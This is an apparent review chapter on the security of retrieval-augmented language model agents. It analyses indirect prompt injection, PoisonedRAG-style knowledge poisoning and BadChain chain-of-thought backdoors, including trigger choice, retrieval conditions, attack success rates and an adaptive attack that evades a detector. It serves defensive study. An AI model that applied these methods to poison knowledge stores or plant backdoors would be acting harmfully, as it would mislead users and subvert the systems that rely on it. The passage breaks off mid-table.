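# Security of Retrieval-Augmented Language Model Agents Against Injected Content and Backdoor Attacks

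## How retrieval-augmented agents work and where planted text can enter

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that looks up stored text for each request and uses it to decide what to say or do. This text, called "the store" here, may include company documents, web pages, worked examples from past tasks, or notes the agent saved in an earlier session. Retrieval helps because the model otherwise knows only what it learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced the technique by connecting a trained language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. The resulting system wrote more specific and factual text than a comparable model without retrieval.

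An agent also takes actions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out what the output calls for, such as running a function, and puts the result into the next prompt. A misleading document can therefore lead an agent to send an email or change a record, whereas in a plain question-answering system it would lead to a wrong answer.

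Anyone who can write to the store can try to influence the agent. Planted text matters only if someone makes a request that retrieves it, the model acts on it, and that action has consequences. Published attacks differ considerably in which of these steps the researchers tested and which they assumed.

### One request, step by step

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Documents are chunked partly because embedding models limit how much text they accept at a time. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

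When a request arrives, an embedding model turns it into numbers too. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), who built the AgentPoison attack, describe how retrieval works in agents that draw on past experience. Each stored record pairs an old request with its solution. The search compares the new request only with the old requests, and returns the solution attached to any match.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows. For a request *q*, a stored item *d* and an embedding model *E*:

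$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. Scores run from −1 to 1. With lists of two numbers, a request at (3, 4) and an item at (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. An item at (8, 6) also scores 0.96, because the score depends only on the arrows' directions, and an item at (−4, 3) scores 0. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of entries.

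The agent then sorts the items by score and passes the best *K* to the language model. There is no fixed pass mark. A planted item *p* gets in when fewer than *K* of the other items score higher than it does. Leaving ties aside, that means

$$\text{sim}(q,p) > s_K(q)$$

where $s_K(q)$ is the *K*th-highest score among the other items in the store. With *K* = 1 the planted item has to beat everything else; Chang and colleagues ran their experiments with *K* = 5. The bar moves with every request, because each request gives every item a new score, and an attacker who cannot read the store does not know where the bar is.

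The system adds the top *K* items to the prompt alongside the user's request and the developer's standing instructions. Some systems rerank the candidates first. The model then writes an answer or picks an action for the surrounding software to carry out, and the result may trigger another round of searching. Some agents also write to memory, so planted text can outlast the session it arrived in. *Bad Memory* (2026) tests this risk across several sessions.

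### An example with five stored items

Suppose an office assistant has five notes in its store and *K* = 3. Four are genuine, and someone has planted the fifth, which falsely claims that a room called the Maple Room has a piano. Two employees each ask a question. The scores are invented.

| Stored note | "How do I book a meeting room for Friday?" | "Which meeting room has a piano?" |
|---|---|---|
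| How to book a meeting room | 0.84 (1st) | 0.58 (3rd) |
| How to cancel a booking | 0.71 (2nd) | 0.37 (4th) |
| Building opening hours | 0.63 (3rd) | 0.22 (5th) |
| Planted note on the Maple Room | 0.52 (4th) | 0.77 (2nd) |
| List of rooms and their equipment | 0.49 (5th) | 0.81 (1st) |

For the question about Friday, the third-highest score among the genuine notes is 0.63. The planted note scores 0.52, so it comes fourth, and the model never reads it. Its text therefore can't affect the answer. If the store had held no note on opening hours, the planted note would have come third with the same score, and the model would have read it.

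For the piano question, the score needed for retrieval drops to 0.37, and the planted note scores well above that. It ranks second, so it enters the prompt along with an equipment list that mentions no piano. The model may repeat the planted note's false claim, follow the list and ignore the note, or answer that the two disagree. Its response depends on the model itself, the other notes and the developer's instructions.

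### Where planted text gets in

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and listed ways that planted text can reach a model. An attacker can leave text on a public web page, in a social media post or in a code repository, where a search may find it. Email is more direct, since an assistant that sorts or summarises mail reads whatever arrives. Users can also introduce the text themselves by copying a passage from the attacker's site into a chat. The text can be invisible to the user, as it was when the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser read hidden instructions on a web page. Greshake and colleagues also noticed that a chatbot with a memory add-on could save retrieved documents, including any injections, along with the conversation.

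Some of these channels are easier for an attacker to use than others. An assistant asked to summarise the page on screen will read that page whatever it contains, so text planted there doesn't have to be selected over other documents. But if an agent retrieves only five passages out of a million, the planted text must be among those five for the agent to read it.

The model receives text from all these channels as one stream. NIST traces many weaknesses of language model applications to this lack of separation between data and instructions, and compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for data. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse", meaning that the agent treats content it was supposed to process as an order.

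### How worked examples steer a model

Retrieved text can also steer a model through examples, without containing any instructions. In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a zero-shot prompt has no examples, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has several. An agent that retrieves old requests with their solutions is in effect building its own few-shot prompt from the examples its similarity search selects.

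In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones and found that 12 models, including GPT-3, performed only slightly worse on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped mostly by showing which labels were possible, what sort of text to expect and how to format the answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting adds reasoning to the examples in a prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models examples containing a question, the steps towards an answer, and the answer. With eight such examples, PaLM 540B, a large Google model, set a new record on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The benefit disappeared when the reasoning came after the answer, which suggests that the steps help the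 model reach the answer. An attacker might therefore want to tamper with them.

Newer models may depend less on worked examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that such examples no longer improved the mathematical reasoning of strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series. The largest model they tried did about as well after they turned half of the example text into filler. Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still gained from the examples.

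There are reasons to doubt that this finding carries over to agents, though it would help if it did, because a poisoned example is harmless when the model ignores it. Cheng and colleagues tested problems that strong models could already solve, where an example adds little. An agent that has to follow a hospital's record-keeping conventions probably needs its examples more. Cheng and colleagues also found that examples still set the format of the answer, and an agent's choice of command may be more like choosing a format than solving a math problem.

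### What the attacker controls and wants

NIST classifies attackers by what they control: the training data, the queries, the outside resources a model reads at run time, or the model itself. It classifies their aims as disrupting a service, making it produce the wrong output, extracting private information, or getting around restrictions on use. The attacks relevant here differ in what the attacker controls and aims to do, as follows.

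| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Text that the agent may read | The agent carries out instructions in that text |
| Knowledge poisoning | Text that the agent may read | The agent believes something false, often one chosen answer to one question |
| In-context backdoor | Worked examples that reach the prompt, and usually the presence of a trigger in the request | A chosen behaviour when the trigger appears, normal behaviour otherwise |
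| Backdoor trained into weights | Training data, or the model itself | The same, with no poisoned examples in the prompt |
| Jailbreak | The request | A response that the model would normally refuse |

In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user, who tries to get around the developer's restrictions. Some jailbreaks are handwritten, while optimisation-based ones come from an automatic search for text that gets past a refusal. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes prompt-only jailbreaks from its count of retrieval attacks because they involve no outside knowledge. The two categories can overlap, since planted text can itself contain a jailbreak.

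Indirect prompt injection and knowledge poisoning require the same access, so NIST classifies poisoned knowledge bases under indirect prompt injection. The distinction still matters because a filter that looks for commands will miss a passage that only gives a wrong date.

A trigger word or phrase activates a backdoor. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between in-context backdoors, which an attacker creates at run time by planting documents, and trained backdoors, which an attacker builds in through training. Deleting the planted documents removes an in-context backdoor but not a trained one. NIST reports that researchers have found cases where trained backdoors survived both further fine-tuning and additional safety training. Tran and colleagues also point out that a trained backdoor can be in the embedding model, causing the search to return the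 attacker's documents whenever the trigger appears.

Many of these attacks assume that a user's request will contain the trigger, but planting text in the store does not put it there. The attacker must either influence what the user submits or choose a trigger that people write anyway.

### Four stages and their success rates

An attack through the store has to get through four stages: the planted text is in the store, the search returns it, the model follows it, and something happens as a result. For text already in the store, and for harm that needs every later stage,

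$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{followed})$$

where the last probability also assumes retrieval. Suppose that a model follows planted text 90% of the time once it has read it, and that 80% of those cases do damage. If the search returns the text for 1 request in 100, the attack works on 0.7% of requests. If the search returns it for 90 in 100, the attack works on about 65%. A paper that reported only the 90% would read the same in both cases.

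An attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack reaches its goal, means little unless the goal is specified. Chen and colleagues report separate rates for retrieval, for the target action given retrieval, and for the final effect, but many studies do not. Chang and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for often ensuring that the model would see the malicious text. In some, the user asks about the "latest email" and the latest email is the attacker's; in others, the collection contains nothing but one malicious text. When they added planted text that had not been tuned for retrieval to 11 standard search collections, one of them with 8.8 million documents, ordinary queries never retrieved it. The earlier tests can be sound measurements of whether models follow injected text, but they provide very little information about how often a model would encounter it.

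One also cannot safely multiply the rate at which planted text is retrieved in one paper by the rate at which models follow it in another, because whether a model follows a planted passage may depend on what else the search returned, as with the equipment list in the piano example. The last stage depends mostly on the system around the model. For example, an agent that cannot send email cannot leak a file by email, even if the model fully follows the injected instructions.

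### Ranking by relevance

Ordinary ranking often keeps out planted text, but only because it keeps out any text that has little to do with the request. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that retrieval systems optimise for relevance in meaning and not for trustworthiness. The cosine formula, for example, has no term for who wrote a passage, when they wrote it, or whether anybody checked it. The survey adds that a sufficiently relevant malicious document will consistently outrank legitimate sources. That is close to true by definition if "sufficiently relevant" means "scores higher". It is harder to establish how often planted text is that relevant to the requests people really make.

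Making the language model more resistant does not change the ranking. Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out that safety training and injection detectors can limit the damage once planted text has reached the model, but neither stops anyone from poisoning the store or manipulating the search. Preventing those attacks requires checks on where text came from and who may add it, which researchers have studied much less than the attacks themselves. In the same survey, 42 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that work mainly by poisoning the store before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on protecting the store.

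## BadChain: a backdoor in chain-of-thought examples

BadChain (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is an in-context backdoor attack on chain-of-thought prompting. The attack adds a trigger to the questions in some of a prompt's worked examples and a false step to the matching reasoning. A model given these examples answered ordinary questions much as before, but gave a wrong answer when a question contained the trigger.

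BadChain places the poisoned examples in the prompt from the start, so its experiments test only whether a model follows them, not whether a search would return them. The tested models are also old (the strongest was a 2023 version of GPT-4), but researchers still use BadChain as a baseline.

### Earlier backdoors and in-context learning

Early backdoor attacks tampered with a model's training. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) also trained a backdoor into the weights rather than placing it in the prompt, and tested whether it would keep working however the user wrote the prompt. In the largest model they tested for this, with 6 billion parameters, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time with each of 12 new prompts.

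*DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, put poisoned examples in the prompt. The examples showed sentiment classification (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) and contained a trigger and false labels. Xiang and colleagues describe this as the first backdoor attack to rely on poisoned examples alone. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), which came out in the same month as BadChain, also planted triggers in prompt examples without fine-tuning the model. But sentiment classification takes little reasoning, and the *DecodingTrust* method failed on harder tasks.

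### What the attacker has to control

The attacker in BadChain can rewrite the examples in the prompt and add the trigger to the user's question. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights or the training data, so the attack works on commercial models that outsiders can only query. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gain control of the prompt by running a malicious prompt-writing service that the user hires, or by intercepting the prompt on its way to the model.

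This is a lot to assume, and an attacker who can edit each question in transit could get a wrong answer more easily by changing the question itself. The backdoor makes more sense if the attacker supplies the examples once and the trigger arrives some other way. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DarkMind*, call attacks of this kind "severe yet largely theoretical", partly because the attacker must intercept questions. They were proposing a rival attack and had a reason to stress this point, but it seems right.

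### Why the added step matters

Suppose the question in a worked example is how many apples are left. The reasoning correctly reaches 6, but the final answer is given as 13. A model that learns from this example can still reason through a new question and report the result, treating the 13 as a mistake.

BadChain removes the disagreement between the reasoning and the wrong answer by adding a step to each poisoned example. The step is tied to the trigger and turns the correct result into the wrong one, so each line follows from the one before. Any clean examples in the prompt lack both the trigger and the step. The model can copy the whole pattern, including using the step only when the trigger appears. This fits the earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that reasoning improves answers only when it comes before them.

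The best evidence for this explanation comes from comparing BadChain with two versions of the *DecodingTrust* attack. Both versions put the trigger in the question and changed the answer, but neither had BadChain's added step. One had ordinary reasoning in its examples and the other had none. Their ASR never exceeded 18.3% on any model or task, and Xiang and colleagues report that poisoning more of the examples did not help. Since the version with reasoning differs from BadChain in little except the added step, that step is probably what makes BadChain work.

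Xiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to explain the trigger. When the examples included the added step, GPT-4 described the trigger as a signal for an extra operation. Without the step, it said the phrase played no significant role. This is weaker evidence, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong or incomplete. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning left out a hint from the prompt 59% of the time, even when the hint had influenced the model.

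### Results on four models

Xiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on six benchmarks. GSM8K, MATH and ASDiv contain maths problems. CSQA has multiple-choice questions about common sense, StrategyQA has yes/no questions that take several steps to answer, and Letter requires joining the last letters of several words. The attacker always aimed to make the model give an altered version of the correct answer, such as "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

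The BadChain experiments used standard chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency, which samples ten responses to the same question and takes the majority answer.

The attack success rate (ASR) here counts a trial as successful if the model writes the malicious step and gives the resulting altered answer, even if its earlier working was wrong. The exact-target rate counts only answers that match the attacker's target, so the model usually has to solve the problem correctly before the malicious step alters the answer. The table gives averages over all six benchmarks, both strategies and two kinds of trigger.

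| Model | Accuracy with no attack | ASR | Exact-target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 58% | 76.6% | 38% |
| PaLM 2 | 66% | 87.1% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 85.1% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 97.0% | 83% |

The gap between the ASR and the exact-target rate was widest for Llama 2 on MATH, at 89.1% versus 6.7% in one setting. Llama 2 solved only about a third of these problems without an attack, so it was mostly adding the malicious step to reasoning that was already wrong. This is of little use to an attacker who wants wrong answers, and almost none to one who wants a particular wrong answer.

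Multiplying each model's normal accuracy by its ASR gives 44%, 58%, 65% and 86%, close to the exact-target rates in the table. This is roughly what would happen if models added the malicious step about as often to wrong working as to right. The exact-target rate will therefore tend to rise with ability, even among models that are equally easy to influence.

To stay hidden, a backdoor should also have little effect on accuracy when the trigger is absent. On GPT-4, BadChain lowered accuracy on such questions by at most 2.3 percentage points on any benchmark. The drop was much more noticeable on Llama 2. In one setting, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49.6% to 30.5%, which an attentive user might notice.

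### Choosing and placing the trigger

Xiang and colleagues chose triggers that were as unrelated as possible to the meaning of the question. Some were strings of characters that don't form a word, and others were rare phrases. The idea is that a model can more easily link the malicious step to something that stands out and has no other role in the question.

BadChain's trigger suits a prompt that already contains the poisoned examples, because the model only has to recognise it. In a retrieval-augmented agent, the trigger would also have to help the search find those examples, and BadChain's design does nothing to ensure this. When Chen and colleagues later ran BadChain against such agents, its triggers often failed to retrieve the poisoned records.

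BadChain works poorly with triggers that people would write anyway. When Guo and colleagues used a common word as the trigger and tested GPT-4o on StrategyQA, the attack succeeded 52% of the time. In a separate test with a rare phrase as the trigger but only one example in the prompt, it succeeded about 10% of the time on arithmetic and common-sense tasks. The second result matters for agents because a search may well return only one poisoned example.

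The trigger's position made a large difference on some tasks. Xiang and colleagues normally put the trigger at the end of the question in both the examples and the user's request. They then tested GPT-4 on 100 questions from each benchmark, moving the trigger only in the request. On GSM8K the ASR was 97.0% with the trigger at the end, 6.0% in the middle and 10.0% at the beginning. It fell similarly on ASDiv but stayed above 90% on CSQA, StrategyQA and Letter.

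BadChain argues that an attacker can find a good position for the trigger by testing a few questions. That is true for an attacker who edits the question, but one who waits for users to write the trigger cannot control where they put it.

### Defences and their cost

Defences that look for poisoned training data or altered weights cannot detect BadChain, because it changes neither. Xiang and colleagues instead tested two defences that scramble the examples. Shuffle randomly reorders the reasoning steps within each example, while Shuffle++ randomly reorders all the words across the steps. The table shows results for GPT-4 with standard prompting. Accuracy is for clean examples, since a defence would have to run on those too.

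| Benchmark | ASR: no defence | ASR: Shuffle | ASR: Shuffle++ | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: Shuffle | Accuracy: Shuffle++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% | 37.7% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 83.6% | 53.5% |
| MATH | 82.4% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 71.5% | 60.6% | 48.6% |
| ASDiv | 95.6% | 37.8% | 0.8% | 91.4% | 84.5% | 55.4% |
| CSQA | 99.6% | 63.4% | 5.3% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| StrategyQA | 99.1% | 48.7% | 0.7% | 82.8% | 81.1% | 79.0% |
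| Letter | 92.6% | 75.6% | 20.9% | 97.0% | 83.3% | 61.8% |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that neither defence is effective. That is fair for arithmetic, since few people would accept losing more than 35 points of accuracy on GSM8K. But on CSQA and StrategyQA, Shuffle++ nearly eliminated the attack while lowering accuracy by less than 4 points. A cruder option, if the model can solve the task unaided, is to drop the examples altogether. Cheng and colleagues' finding on worked examples makes this more attractive than it would have been in 2024, at least for maths.

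Later work has tried to detect the malicious step in the model's output. The method of Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, compares how likely each token of the reasoning is with and without the prompt. For a prompt *x* and a reasoning token $r_t$ that follows the tokens $r_{<t}$, the score is

$$s_t=\log\frac{P(r_t\mid x,r_{<t})}{P(r_t\mid r_{<t})}$$

If a token has probability 0.9 with the prompt and 0.6 without it, the score is about 0.4. If the probability without the prompt is 0.01, the score is 4.5. A malicious step tends to produce a run of high scores, because the model would rarely write it without the prompt. STAR keeps a running total of the scores, subtracting a fixed amount at each token, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

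With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean responses, STAR caught at least 99.7% of BadChain attacks on two 8-billion-parameter models. However, it needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers do not fully disclose, so for commercial models it is mainly useful to the providers.

Park and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack and concluded that evading STAR makes BadChain much less effective. But on StrategyQA with Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, the adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, and STAR caught only about a quarter of the cases at the same false-alarm rate.

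Training the model to resist has achieved less so far. In *Thought Purity*, Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward models for marking suspicious steps and recovering the correct answer. Averaged over their four benchmarks, ASR fell only from 75% to 73% on Qwen3 8B and from 36% to 34% on a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, although they report the reduction as significant.

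### Are stronger reasoners more susceptible?

Xiang and colleagues concluded that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy and the highest attack success rate (ASR), and Llama 2 had the lowest of each. Self-consistency, which generally improves accuracy, had an ASR at least as high as that of standard prompting in 41 of 48 comparisons.

Four models are weak evidence for a trend, and PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 do not fit it, since PaLM 2 was less accurate but had a slightly higher ASR. The number of poisoned examples also varied between models, so the test conditions were not exactly the same.

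The claim has nonetheless spread. The survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) states that better reasoning paradoxically makes models more susceptible to such backdoors. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *BackdoorLLM* after running BadChain on five Llama models. The results are more mixed when averaged over the benchmarks in each of the later studies.

| Study | Model | Mean ASR |
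|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, six benchmarks | Llama 2 7B | 42% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 50% |
| | Llama 2 70B | 42% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 56% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 63% |
| Xue and colleagues, four benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 59% |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 36% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 75% |
| Park and colleagues, five benchmarks | Llama 3 8B | 59% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 90% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 73% |
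| | Qwen3 32B | 81% |

Within a study, larger models were usually more susceptible, but Llama 2 showed no such trend from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues point to GSM8K as their clearest case of susceptibility increasing with size, but the ASR there was already above 80% for the smallest model, and most of the growth was in the exact-target rate, which rises with accuracy anyway. The newer results also include exceptions. On CSQA, Park and colleagues measured 95.2% for Qwen3 8B and 57.2% for the larger Qwen3 32B.

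Figures from different studies are hard to compare. For Llama 2 70B with a non-word trigger, Li and colleagues found an average of 42%, whereas the original results average about 72% with standard prompting. The original tests of Llama 2 used only 100 to 230 questions per benchmark, but a 30-point gap is probably too big to be sampling noise. Details of the prompt or the model version may matter as much as reasoning ability.

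Reasoning ability is also distinct from model size. Xue and colleagues test its effect most directly by comparing two Llama models, an ordinary one and a distilled one with extra training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The distilled model was less susceptible than the ordinary one, at 36% against 59%, and slightly more accurate on clean questions. Xue and colleagues nevertheless write that intelligent reasoning models are easier to manipulate, based on a comparison between Qwen3 and the distilled model. Most of the difference between the two Llamas comes from GSM8K and StrategyQA, and the tests were not tailored to how each model reasons at length, so this single pair can't settle whether reasoning ability makes a model more or less susceptible.

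A different attack provides some evidence for the claim. Guo and colleagues put their backdoor in the instructions of a customised assistant, with no poisoned examples. On common-sense questions with standard prompting, it succeeded in 72.0% of activated cases on OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, but only 26.0% on GPT-3.5. Weaker models often recognised the trigger but failed to carry out the attacker's instructions.

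Reasoning models can check their own work, which is a reason to expect the opposite. Foerster and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning that strayed into a different problem. In the strongest case, 63.75% of the model's reasoning strayed, but only 14% of its final answers did. The model often corrected itself or ignored the stray reasoning when it answered. However, the poisoned training data had clean final answers, which must have made recovery easier, whereas BadChain's examples contain false answers as well as false reasoning.

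Other backdoors for reasoning models have also moved from the prompt to the weights. When the trigger appears, the backdoor in *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) makes a model skip its reasoning, and the one in *BadThink* (2025) makes it reason for longer than necessary. Both require the victim to use a tampered model, so they do not show whether an untampered model would learn a bad pattern from its prompt.

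The trend has therefore only partly continued. Larger models have usually been more susceptible to BadChain, but training a model to reason has not clearly made it more susceptible. None of these studies tested BadChain on a model newer than Qwen3, released in 2025.

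## PoisonedRAG: false passages in a knowledge base

PoisonedRAG (Zou, Geng and colleagues, February 2024) is a knowledge poisoning attack on question-answering systems. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants a few passages in the knowledge base so that the system gives the false answer when somebody asks the question. In the paper's example, the system names Tim Cook when a user asks who runs OpenAI. The attack needs no trigger, because the question itself is enough to make the system retrieve the planted passages.

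Zou and colleagues put their poisoned text in knowledge bases with millions of other passages and ran a real search, which the BadChain researchers did not do. With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. In most of those trials, though, nearly all the retrieved passages in the prompt were planted, so the model had little or no true text to compare them with. Later studies that kept true passages in the prompt better show how easily a model is misled.

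### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker in PoisonedRAG cannot read the knowledge base, query the language model or see its weights. In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the embedding model either. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the embedding model's weights, which is plausible because many systems use a public embedding model.

In both versions the attacker has to get passages into the store, perhaps by editing Wikipedia or by working at the company that owns the store. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. PoisonedRAG relies on a weaker assumption than BadChain because nobody has to tamper with the user's question, but the attacker does have to know roughly what the user will ask.

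### The retrieval and generation conditions

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a planted passage *p*, a target question *q* and a false answer *a*. The retrieval condition is that the passage scores among the top *K* for that question. The generation condition is that the language model *M* gives the false answer when the planted passage is the only one it reads:

$$M(q,\{p\}) = a$$

The reasoning is that a passage that misleads the model on its own is also more likely to mislead it alongside others. That seems right, but the model may still answer from a true passage in the same context. Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary, which is slightly too strong for the generation condition, because five passages might together mislead a model that none of them would mislead alone.

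Other attacks that met only one condition rarely succeeded. On one dataset, text that matched the question but contained no answer filled all five places in the prompt, yet succeeded 3% of the time. Text from an adapted optimisation-based jailbreak never reached the prompt and succeeded 2% of the time.

Zou and colleagues also tested false passages not tuned for retrieval. On the same dataset, these made up about half of the retrieved passages, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. On another dataset, they made up nearly all of the retrieved passages, and the attack always succeeded. A false statement about a subject is already relevant to questions about that subject, so ordinary queries are more likely to retrieve it than injected instructions, which they often fail to retrieve.

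### Results in stores of millions

The experiments used three public question sets, each with its own knowledge base. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO draws on web pages from Bing. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each set, planted five passages per question and set *K* to 5. They tested eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, two sizes of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna. Without an attack, the system with PaLM 2 answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

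The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of target questions for which the system's answer contains the attacker's false answer. It therefore reflects both whether the system retrieves the false passages and whether the model follows them. The table shows the black-box results.

| Dataset | Passages in the store | Share of the top five that was planted | ASR across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
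| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 96% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100% | 93–99% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 89% | 89–96% |

Knowing the embedding model's weights hardly helped the attacker. The white-box version had a higher ASR than the black-box version in 11 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and a lower one in 10. Hiding which embedding model a system uses would therefore have given little protection.

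The attack also worked against more elaborate systems. Systems using two retrieval methods that check passages for relevance still gave the false answer 73% to 87% of the time in the black-box setting. This is unsurprising because the planted passages are relevant. The attack was less successful against an agent that ran its own searches, with an ASR of 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. One likely reason is that the agent writes its own queries, which may differ from the question the attacker prepared for.

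### How a tiny share of the store fills the prompt

Five passages are about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions store. Even all 500 planted passages, for all 100 questions, are only about 0.02% of it. But the model reads only *K* passages, and if *m* of them are planted, their share of what it reads is

$$\frac{m}{K}$$

When the retriever returns five passages (*K* = 5), one planted passage among them is 20% of the evidence, three are 60%, and five are all of it. These shares do not depend directly on the size of the store. A larger store makes the attack harder only if it has more passages that score well on the target question, and most of the added passages are about other topics. In a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the black-box attack success rate (ASR) was still at least 94%.

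Zou and colleagues also measured the ASR with a fixed number of planted passages among the five. These are the black-box results.

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

So the attacker doesn't need a majority. Two planted passages out of five were enough for most questions, and one was enough for about half.

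The main experiments mostly correspond to the bottom row, since planted passages took an average of 4.8 of the five places on Natural Questions. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that a test like this shows whether a model follows what it is given, not whether it can reason about conflicting evidence. The objection is a good one, because the prompt told the model to answer from the retrieved passages, and models usually comply with such an instruction. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models told to answer only from a supplied document followed it 95% to 99% of the time. An ASR of 97% is therefore about what one would expect from a model that follows its developer's instructions when nothing in the prompt is true.

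### The original defence tests

Zou and colleagues tried four defences. The first reworded the user's question before the search so that the planted passages might no longer match it. This lowered the black-box ASR by only 6 to 12 percentage points, so the attacker does not need to predict the user's exact words.

A perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, could not reliably separate planted passages from genuine ones because the planted passages were mostly ordinary, fluent prose. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because the planted passages all differed.

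Retrieving more passages reduced the ASR more than the other three defenses did. With *K* = 50, five planted passages make up at most a tenth of the retrieved passages, and the black-box ASR on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. Zou and colleagues count this as a failure, and 41% is far too high for a system that people rely on. Longer prompts also cost more, and an attacker could respond by planting more passages.

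Researchers have since tested many detectors and methods of combining evidence on PoisonedRAG. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that the planted passages in many of these tests shared a feature that gave them away, so the published detection rates may be too high.

### Limits of the original experiments

PoisonedRAG targets one question at a time. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions it did not target, the search returned a planted passage for 0.3% of them in the black-box setting, and none of the answers changed. This makes the attack hard to notice, but it also forces an attacker who wants to mislead people about a topic, such as a company, to guess many of the questions they will ask.

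The questions were also short and factual, and such questions often have few relevant passages to compete with the planted ones. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked 50 ordinary queries from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. The "clean" passages in these experiments are therefore often irrelevant, which partly explains the 48% success rate for a single planted passage.

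A smaller problem is that the automatic check counted any response containing the false answer as a success, including one that said the answer was true only "in an alternate universe". When Zou and colleagues checked the black-box responses by hand for five models, the ASR for each model changed by no more than five percentage points. The experiments did not measure whether a user would believe the false answer or what an agent would do with it.

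### CorruptRAG and the single passage

Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that planting five passages per question takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one, but the attacker must know the correct answer as well as the question. This adds little difficulty, because anyone who can use the system can ask it for the answer.

An attacker with only one passage can no longer outnumber the true ones, so that passage has to influence the model's answer more than they do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested two versions of CorruptRAG on the same three datasets with four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, and again with *K* = 5. They also tested black-box PoisonedRAG limited to one passage.

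| Dataset | PoisonedRAG, one passage | CorruptRAG, both versions |
|---|---|---|
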